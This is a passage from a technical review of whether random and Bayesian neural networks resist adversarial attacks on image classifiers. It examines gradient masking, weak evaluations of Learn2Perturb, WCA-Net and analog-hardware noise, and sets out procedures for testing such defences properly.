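| Parameter-space variational | 99.2% / 0.6% | 92.6% / 5.5% | 94.8% / 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 99.3% / 0.6% | 92.6% / 5.5% | 93.5% / 5.2% |
| Deterministic | 99.3% / 1.1% | 92.3% / 8.0% | 93.5% / 4.7% |

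No Bayesian network was meaningfully more robust than the deterministic one. Testing only with FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, would have made the function-space network look more robust. On CIFAR-10, it kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 24.0% for the deterministic network, but this 20-point lead disappeared under PGD.

Attacks with bounds this large defeat almost any network that wasn't adversarially trained, so a small benefit could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested smaller bounds with a range of training settings. Accuracy varied a lot with the settings and random seeds, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

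Their HMC test used a network with only about 100,000 weights. The 100 samples they collected, after discarding the first 100, may be too few to represent the exact posterior. They don't dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they object that it doesn't seem to describe real networks.

### Replies and later evidence

The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues still reports an advantage for Bayesian networks, though with lower figures. On MNIST at a bound of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for the deterministic network. The HMC network was less accurate than the deterministic one on clean images, at 91.4% against 98.4%.

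HMC may have helped at this smaller bound, but the prior may also have made the network smoother but less accurate. Blaas and Roberts found such a trade-off in 2021, when narrow priors made variational networks more robust but less able to fit the data. The attack may also have been too weak, because it still averaged the gradients of individual draws.

Bortolussi and colleagues also used the black-box attack ZOO and found it much less effective on the Bayesian networks. This evidence is only partly independent, because if the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, small changes to the picture don't change the output, and ZOO has no differences from which to estimate a gradient.

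Later tests by others mostly support the findings of Feng and colleagues. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), an attack reduced the accuracy of a Bayesian ResNet-18 that detects generated faces to between 0% and 3.07% on the five sets of fakes tested. By contrast, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) reports robustness under attack for priors that push most weights towards zero. Its networks have a single hidden layer of only 16 units, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

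### Uncertainty as a detector

A Bayesian network that misclassifies attacked pictures might still recognise that they were attacked. If its predictions for unfamiliar inputs vary between draws of its weights, it could refuse to answer when the averaged prediction is too uncertain. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that this worked for pictures of cats and dogs.

Feng and colleagues traced that result to errors too. The code clipped noisy comparison pictures to values between 0 and 1 although their pixels ran from 0 to 255, which made them all look nearly alike. It also left batch normalisation in training mode, so each prediction depended on the other pictures in the batch, and it processed the clean, noisy and attacked pictures in separate batches. One could find the clipping by looking at the noisy pictures, and the normalisation error by moving a picture to a different batch. After corrections,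 the detector did no better than chance.

In their own tests, half the pictures were clean and half attacked, and the network rejected the pictures it was most uncertain about first. The score was the accuracy on the remaining pictures, averaged over all rejection rates. If the attack fools the network every time, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean pictures first scores 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks scored 77% to 85% under FGSM but only 20% to 23% under PGD, even though PGD was aimed only at lowering accuracy. PGD made the networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their answers on clean pictures. HMC on MNIST was an exception, scoring 63% under PGD and 60% under an attack that also lowered uncertainty.

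An attacker can also target the uncertainty itself. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, made a small Bayesian network uncertain about digits and confident about pictures of letters, which it had never seen in training. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between the two. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) still reports successful detection, with uncertainty rising from 0.278 to 0.555 as the perturbation bound increased from 0.001 to 0.05. That test used FGSM, which Feng and colleagues' detectors also handled well.

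Attacks on accuracy and attacks on uncertainty should be run separately. When Arce and colleagues attacked their undefended MNIST network for 50 steps, its accuracy fell to 6% if every step targeted accuracy, but only to 53% if half the steps targeted uncertainty.

### A working procedure

Feng and colleagues end their review with seven recommendations. Combined with the checks above, they give this procedure:

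1. Train the control, a Bayesian network with the same architecture and prior but only clean pictures, and a deterministic network to match.
2. Set the normalisation layers to test mode and leave the random layers on. With the draw fixed, a picture's output should not depend on the rest of its batch.
3. Check that the loss is near zero for confident correct predictions, and record the share of zero gradients at every step.
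4. Run PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction, starting with 10 draws per step and a step size of a tenth of the bound. Increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.
5. Compare the result with FGSM and random changes of the same size. PGD should do more damage than either.
6. Raise the bound until accuracy approaches zero. If it doesn't, fix one draw and attack it as a deterministic network.
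7. If PGD still fails, run AutoAttack. If the system rejects uncertain pictures, attack its uncertainty as well.
8. Only then attack the adversarially trained network with the same code.

The control also tests the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 without adversarial training should have an accuracy of around 5% or lower under attack, whether or not it is Bayesian. If its accuracy is still 40%, the accuracy measured with the same attack on the adversarially trained network is unreliable too.

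### What the control implies for adversarially trained networks

The control makes it unlikely that Adv-BNN's published lead on CIFAR-10 arises because a distribution over weights is robust by itself. If it were, the Bayesian ResNet-18s should have kept far more accuracy than the deterministic one, but they were all within about half a point of it. Designers therefore can't expect a gain on the grounds that Bayesian networks are robust in general.

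The distribution could still add something to adversarial training. Suppose random weights make the smallest successful perturbation 30% larger. An undefended network that fails at 1/255 would then fail at 1.3/255, and a test at 8/255 would show no benefit. An adversarially trained network that fails at 7/255 on some pictures would then fail only at 9.1/255, and the same test would count those pictures as robust. Adversarial training also changes the distribution itself, and therefore how much the draws disagree.

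Measuring the control at several small bounds would show whether such a lengthening exists without adversarial training.

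## Judging a network that still looks robust after averaging

High accuracy under an averaged-gradient attack can mean that a random network is robust, or that the attack fails for a reason that averaging doesn't fix. Learn2Perturb and WCA-Net are good cases for distinguishing the two. Their designers averaged gradients over 80 and 50 draws, respectively, and both networks still looked far more robust than the baselines in the same papers. Later attacks were much more successful against both networks.

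### Learn2Perturb

Jeddi and colleagues designed Learn2Perturb in 2020 to keep the noise from fading during training, as it does in parametric noise injection (PNI). It adds Gaussian noise to the activations, with a separate trainable strength θ for every element of a layer's output. After 20 epochs without noise, training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the noise strengths fixed and update the weights, giving clean and PGD-perturbed pictures equal weight in the loss.
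2. Hold the weights fixed and update the noise strengths, using the gradient of the same loss plus a term that rewards noise.

For each strength, the reward term is

$$\gamma\,g(\theta) = -\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 10^{-4}$$

The reward's gradient pushes θ upwards in proportion to $1/(\tau\sqrt\theta)$. This push grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so the noise can't disappear. Because τ is a harmonic sum over the epochs, it grows from 1 to about 6.4 over 330 noisy epochs. The reward therefore shrinks to about a sixth of its initial size, and the noise can settle.

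The average strength rose and then leveled off. But unlike PNI, Learn2Perturb doesn't scale its noise to the spread of the values it disturbs, so a growing θ doesn't prove that the noise grew relative to the signal.

Most of the benefit seems to come from having noise at all rather than from fitting it to the loss. When Jeddi and colleagues updated the noise strengths with the reward term alone, accuracy under PGD fell from 51.1% to 50.2% on ResNet-20 and from 56.1% to 53.3% on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell by two to three points.

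### Small drops and large losses

Jeddi and colleagues tested three random designs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first with ordinary seven-step PGD and then with gradients averaged over 80 draws. They don't name the architecture for the averaged test, so the table is based on the assumption that it was the ResNet-18.

| | Clean | PGD, single draw | PGD, 80 draws | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 43.9% | – | – |
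| PNI | 87.2% | 49.4% | 48.65% | 0.8 |
| Adv-BNN | 82.2% | 53.6% | 51.19% | 2.4 |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.3% | 56.1% | 53.34% | 2.7 |

They concluded from these small drops that none of the three designs suffers from obfuscated gradients. In the independent retests, the drops were far larger for the same kinds of network.

Part of Learn2Perturb's apparent gain comes from a weak baseline. Its 53.34% is 9.4 points above the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table, but that network's 43.9% is low for the architecture. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) lists 56.6% under PGD for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The TRADES network's clean accuracy is 84.9%, nearly the same as Learn2Perturb's. The comparison is rough because the attacks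 may differ in their number of steps, but it shows no clear gain from the noise.

The length of the attack also matters. Jeddi and colleagues averaged over many draws but apparently used only seven steps. When Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged over 16 draws in 2022 and changed nothing else, Learn2Perturb lost 4.5 points and PNI lost 1.5. The two groups therefore roughly agree about the effect of averaging alone on CIFAR-10. The large losses came from other changes to the attack. PGD100, a stronger version of PGD, reduced Learn2Perturb's accuracy to 20.5%, and smoothing the loss over nearby images lowered it to 18.2%.

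Those low figures need some caution. PGD100 most likely means 100 steps in the 2022 paper, but in the same group's 2021 paper it means 100 random restarts. If it means restarts here too, and a single wrong answer counted as a successful attack, chance errors explain some of the lost accuracy. The group also retrained the networks, yet its ten-step results for PNI and Learn2Perturb, 49.4% and 56.1%, match the published ones to the decimal. If those results were copied, the fall from 56.1% to 20.5% compares the published network with the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy of a wide ResNet with Learn2Perturb fell only from 45.3% to 40.0% under PGD100.

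Averaging alone reduced the measured robustness of Adv-BNN on STL-10 and PNI on ImageNet more, but those networks also differed in image size, training data and training attack, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Learn2Perturb's 53.34% on CIFAR-10 is best read as an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since it was measured with a short attack.

### WCA-Net and its bound

WCA-Net, the design in the 2021 paper by Eustratiadis and colleagues, trains only on clean pictures. It therefore tests a bolder idea than the other designs, that learned noise could replace adversarial training. A ResNet-18 computes features $f(x)$ and reduces them to 32 numbers. The network adds noise to these numbers just before its last linear layer:

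$$h(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The covariance matrix Σ allows the noise on different features to be correlated. The network learns a triangular matrix $L$ during training, and Σ is computed as $LL^\top$, which is always a valid covariance.

The theory behind it covers two classes. Let $m$ be the noise-free margin, positive if the answer is right, and let $w$ be the weights of the last layer. The noisy margin is then Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, so one draw gives a wrong answer with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. Suppose a perturbation can lower $m$ by at most Δ. The slope of Φ is never steeper than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives

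$$\text{increase in error under attack} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

More noise along the direction of $w$ lowers this limit. Training therefore minimises

$$L_C - \sum_i \ln\big(w_i^\top \Sigma w_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \|w_i\|^2$$

where $L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss and $i$ runs over the classes. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit, and Eustratiadis and colleagues penalise a large Σ in the same way. The reward pulls the weight vectors towards the directions in which the noise is strongest. Correlated noise makes this easier, because those directions no longer have to follow single features. With independent noise, accuracy under PGD was 55.9%; with correlated noise it was 71.4%.

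The bound is correct, but we can conclude little about this network from it, because the loss rewards a large $s$ and does not limit Δ. If the ResNet makes all its features ten times larger, both $m$ and Δ grow about tenfold, the noise hardly matters, and the classification loss falls. Nothing in ordinary training on clean images keeps Δ small.

The bound also stops being useful once Δ is more than 2.5 times $s$, because it then exceeds one and allows any loss of accuracy. WCA-Net classifies 93.2% of clean pictures correctly with a single draw, against 93.3% for the undefended network, so the noise rarely changes a clean answer and most margins must be several times $s$. At a margin of $3s$, the noise flips 0.13% of answers, and any perturbation strong enough to cross that margin is too large for the bound to help. Eustratiadis and colleagues confirmed the bound on a linear classifier for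 handwritten zeros and ones, where they could calculate Δ exactly, but they had to rely on attacks for a deep network.

### What the attacks on WCA-Net found

The main test used ten steps of PGD, each averaged over 50 draws. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 draws, so the number of draws was probably adequate, but the step size was less adequate. Each step changed a pixel value by a tenth of the bound, so an attack that starts at the original picture reaches the bound only if all ten steps move the pixel in the same direction. If each step has the right sign 84% of the time, pixels move in the right direction by an average of 68% of the bound.

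They also ran PGD with 100 restarts and the black-box Square attack over a wide range of bounds. These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | WCA-Net, PGD | WCA-Net, Square | Undefended, PGD | Undefended, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 32.9% |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 50.4% | 0% | 12.4% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
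| 16/255 | 69.7% | 48.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 32/255 | 56.4% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 28.2% | 36.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 128/255 | 10.5% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

Two results are odd. At 8/255, the network's accuracy is 22 points lower under an attack that doesn't use gradients than under one that does. And PGD lowers accuracy by 20 points at 1/255, but by only 3.5 more when the bound grows to 16/255. By comparison, the adversarially trained VGG network in the Adv-BNN paper lost 27 points between bounds of about 4/255 and 9/255.

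Gradient masking would explain both results. If the gradient is useless for most pictures, PGD succeeds on the few where the gradient works, even at a tiny bound, and a larger bound adds almost no successes. Square doesn't use the gradient, so it finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.

Chance could explain the Square column instead, if the attack stops at the first wrong answer and so counts errors caused by the noise alone as successes. If the network misclassifies a picture once in 10,000 passes, 5,000 queries would produce an error 39% of the time, but 100 restarts would do so only 1% of the time. This would explain why the Square results hardly depend on the bound.

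To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator can save the pictures that Square returns and have the network classify each one with, say, 1,000 new draws. If the network still misclassifies a picture on most draws, the picture is a real adversarial example that PGD missed. If it classifies the picture correctly on most draws, Square succeeded by chance. As a control, the evaluator can submit each unaltered picture as many times as Square queries the network and count how many pictures the network misclassifies at least once.

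The 2021 paper reports a similar test. The group chose 100 images on which FGSM could fool the network, tried 1,000 random perturbations of each, and replaced the original with a perturbed version whenever one caused an error. The network then classified 98 of the 100 correctly. Either the random search found few errors or most of them didn't recur, and the paper doesn't report how many images the group replaced.

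Other results in the paper favour masking, whatever the explanation for Square. Because the noise enters just before a linear layer, averaging the raw scores over unlimited draws gives exactly the noise-free network. Averaging over ten draws shrinks the noise by a factor of 3.2, yet accuracy under PGD fell only from 71.4% to 68.8%. A nearly noise-free ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples would thus beat the best adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the paper's comparison by 12 points. Randomness can't be what stops the attack on this averaged network. The cause may be that the reward for noise pushes training towards very large scores, which saturate the softmax and make gradients vanish. Counting zero gradients would test this.

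Adversarial training did not help either, and accuracy under PGD stayed at 70.4%. On an ordinary network, it raises that figure from near zero to about 50%. At 1/255, Square lowered accuracy more than PGD even on the table's undefended network. That network has no randomness to distort gradients or cause lucky errors, so the PGD attack itself was weak at that bound.

A year later, in 2022, Eustratiadis and colleagues changed their view and described WCA-Net's rough loss surface as a form of gradient obfuscation. Their smoothed version of PGD100 reduced a retrained WCA-Net's accuracy to 37.6%, and a smoothed attack of a different type, VMI-FGSM, reduced it to 34.8%. Both figures are well below the accuracy that remained under the Square attack.

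The two-class formula also suggests a simpler attack. The error probability $\Phi(-m/s)$ rises whenever $m$ falls, and the perturbation doesn't affect $s$. The best perturbation against the noise-free network is therefore also the best one against the random network. An attacker can switch off the noise, run any standard attack and use the resulting image against the random network, without averaging gradients.

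### Five checks, in order

These cases suggest checks to run when accuracy stays high after averaging. The early ones are meant to find a better attack, and the later ones help explain its results.

1. **Use more draws and more steps.** Double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, then do the same for the steps. Choose a step size that lets a pixel value cross the allowed range several times. If the accuracy is still high, average over nearby pictures too.

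2. **Attack without the network's own gradients.** Run Square, and average the loss over several passes before accepting a change. Transfer examples from an adversarially trained deterministic network and from the same network with its noise off. If any of these beats the white-box attack on fresh draws, the white-box attack is inadequate. As with ZOO and PNI, a black-box attack that fails proves little.

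3. **Plot accuracy against the bound.** Start at zero, with as many queries as the attack makes, so that any loss there measures chance errors. The curve should then fall steadily and reach zero. A sharp drop followed by a plateau suggests that the attack works on only some of the pictures.

4. **Fix the draws.** Give the attacker one set of random values and let the network answer with the same set. The network is now deterministic, so the standard AutoAttack applies. Repeat this for several sets and for the noise-off network. If accuracy falls to the level of the deterministic baseline, any advantage of the random version depends on keeping the draw secret. If it stays high, randomness isn't the cause, and the evaluator should look for vanishing gradients or a rough loss surface.

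5. **Score everything again on fresh draws.** Pool the pictures from all the attacks. Use one set of new draws to choose the most harmful version of each picture and another to score it.

Testing on fresh draws removes lucky successes, but it can also overstate a network's robustness if the attack stops too early. On Jeddi and colleagues' networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the adversarially trained network every time, but Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy because the attack stops just past the decision boundary. When the attack had to pass the boundary by a margin of 5 in the raw scores, accuracy fell to 34.8% for Learn2Perturb and from 66.9% to 0.8% for PNI. An evaluator who finds that many successes vanish on fresh draws should therefore strengthen the attack before trusting the higher score.

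### Random weight sampling

Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), multiply the input of the first convolution by random weights with a trainable mean and standard deviation, and train the network adversarially. They impose a lower limit on the standard deviations so that different draws produce dissimilar gradients, so the noise is openly intended to disturb the attack. In their tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training without this limit drove the noise towards zero, as in PNI, and the gain under PGD shrank from 17.3 points to 2.4.

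| | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| With random weights | 83.7% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Stronger attacks lower the baseline's accuracy more. With random weights the order is reversed, so a single step lowers accuracy more than 20 steps do, and AutoAttack lowers it least. This happens because the test draws the random weights once, runs the whole PGD attack against that draw, and then classifies the picture with a new draw. More steps fit the picture more closely to weights that won't be used to classify it. Ma and colleagues themselves say this turns the white-box attack into a black-box one.

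*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023) includes a test labelled EOT, in which the attack makes a new draw at every step but computes each gradient from a single draw, without averaging. Even so, accuracy fell by 13.4 points, leaving a gain of 6.8 over the baseline. The same drop from the 17.3-point gain in the main results would leave only 3.9, so the authors may have retrained the network for this test. They attribute the loss to a closer match between the gradients during the attack and those of the network that makes the final prediction, which is what a better attack should achieve.

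The supplement reports 77.7% accuracy under the Square attack, against 54.7% for the baseline. Square missed many adversarial examples, since a single FGSM step reduced accuracy to 66.5%. A more useful control is to train the network on clean images only. Its accuracy under PGD was then 3.4%, even with the lenient procedure, so random weights cannot replace adversarial training in this design.

The obvious missing test is an averaged attack, which would need many draws because the design makes the gradients of different draws nearly perpendicular. Attacks on fixed, known draws would take less compute and could show whether each individual network is any better than the baseline. The baseline also helps in judging older claims, since its 52.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD is only about one point below the 53.34% that Learn2Perturb kept after averaging.

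The supplement's comparison with other random networks isn't reliable either. It repeats figures from Jeddi and colleagues, whose table gives 54.62% for both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb at three network depths. Another of their tables gives 54.84% for one of those networks, so some of the entries are probably copying errors.

### Noise in analog hardware

In the designs so far, the random numbers come from software, and an attacker with the code can draw as many as needed. Analog chips add noise that nobody can copy exactly. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device and multiply by passing currents through a grid of these devices. Programming a device leaves a small error that stays roughly constant, and every later read adds new noise. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues studied the effect on robustness in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial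 Attacks* (2020), before anyone tested it on a real chip.

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran that test with a ResNet for CIFAR-10 in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024; Nature Communications, 2025). They trained the network with weight noise so that it would tolerate the analog hardware, but not on adversarial examples. On the analog chip it classified 84.3% of clean pictures correctly, about four percentage points less than in exact arithmetic. They generated adversarial pictures with PGD, Square and one-pixel attacks on a software model of the chip, then tested them on the chip itself. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on a digital accelerator or an ordinary floating-point network.

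They then gave the attacker full access to the hardware. The attacker records the inputs $x_b$ and outputs $\tilde y_b$ of each layer and estimates its real weights by solving

$$\hat G = \arg\min_G \sum_{b} \big\|G x_b - \tilde y_b\big\|_2$$

The attacker then builds an ordinary network from these estimates and computes gradients on it. Fitting over many inputs should average out much of the read noise and recover the fixed programming errors. This attack was stronger than the one built on the chip model but weaker than the corresponding attack on digital hardware.

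So part of the reported robustness came from the attacker's ignorance of one particular chip. It is unclear how much of the rest is real. The main text does not describe averaging gradients over repeated reads, and the attack can become outdated as the chip's conductances drift. The experiment also has no adversarially trained network for comparison, and Lammie and colleagues concede that dedicated defences may work better.

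Their most useful result for the fourth check comes from simulation. They compared noise drawn once per simulated chip with noise redrawn for every batch, adjusting both so that they lowered clean accuracy by five points. Both gave about the same protection, and noise on the outputs of the grid protected better than noise on the weights. If the attacker computed gradients on the same fixed values that the network used to answer, changing gradients can't explain the protection from fixed noise. If the attacker used different values, the test measures how well adversarial examples transfer between chips. A perturbation made for one chip may fail on the next, so attacking many devices would take more work, but this doesn't protect a chip that the attacker has physical access to.

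### Noise modelled on biological neurons

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so several groups have asked whether this variability protects perception. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) studied image networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, including its noise, and speech networks that add Gaussian noise after a model of the inner ear. Each PGD step against the newly built random networks followed the mean of several noisy gradients, so these tests meet the basic requirement of averaging.

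Dapello and colleagues propose a way that noise could protect a network without misleading the attacker. Noise spreads the internal representation of one picture into a cloud. If a small perturbation moves the cloud by less than its own width, the clean and attacked versions overlap, and later layers can't reliably tell them apart. To measure the overlap, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two clouds and recorded how often it failed. Pinot and colleagues' theorem on Gaussian noise relies on the same logic and has the same weakness, which is that larger perturbations separate the clouds. In the image networks, the protection was clearest at perturbation bounds of 1/255 and below, and an adversarially trained network kept its representations more stable. The measured overlap also depends on the attack, because a better perturbation might move the cloud further.

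The speech networks passed a version of the noise-off test. Networks with noise only during training were more robust than networks that never had any, and keeping the noise on during the attack and the test increased robustness further. Moderate noise worked best because too much also destroyed information about the words.

In June 2026, Preble and colleagues used noise whose correlations follow the effects of an attack. They ran clean and attacked pictures through a trained network, measured how the activations of one layer differed, and computed the covariance of those differences. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, so the noise was largest in the directions in which attacks move the activations most. Finally, they froze the weights up to that point and retrained the rest on clean pictures.

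The evaluation of correlated noise used a small network on Fashion-MNIST and the standard attacks of a public toolbox. It reports no averaging over draws. At a bound of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network with correlated noise kept 33% accuracy under AutoPGD, 35% under PGD, 50% under the one-step attack and 75% under Square. With independent noise of equal strength in every unit, it kept 4% under AutoPGD. The attacks rank in the expected order, and accuracy under AutoPGD falls steadily as the bound grows, from 72% at 0.04 to 25% at 0.18. These networks therefore show none of the anomalies of WCA-Net or random weight sampling.

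The advantage of correlated over independent noise still needs to be tested with an attack that averages gradients over the noise, because noise along the directions that matter to an attacker may also disturb gradients more. Under PGD at a bound of 0.1, an adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy and the network with correlated noise kept 57%. That comparison doesn't need an averaged attack, because a stronger attack on the noisy network could only widen the gap.
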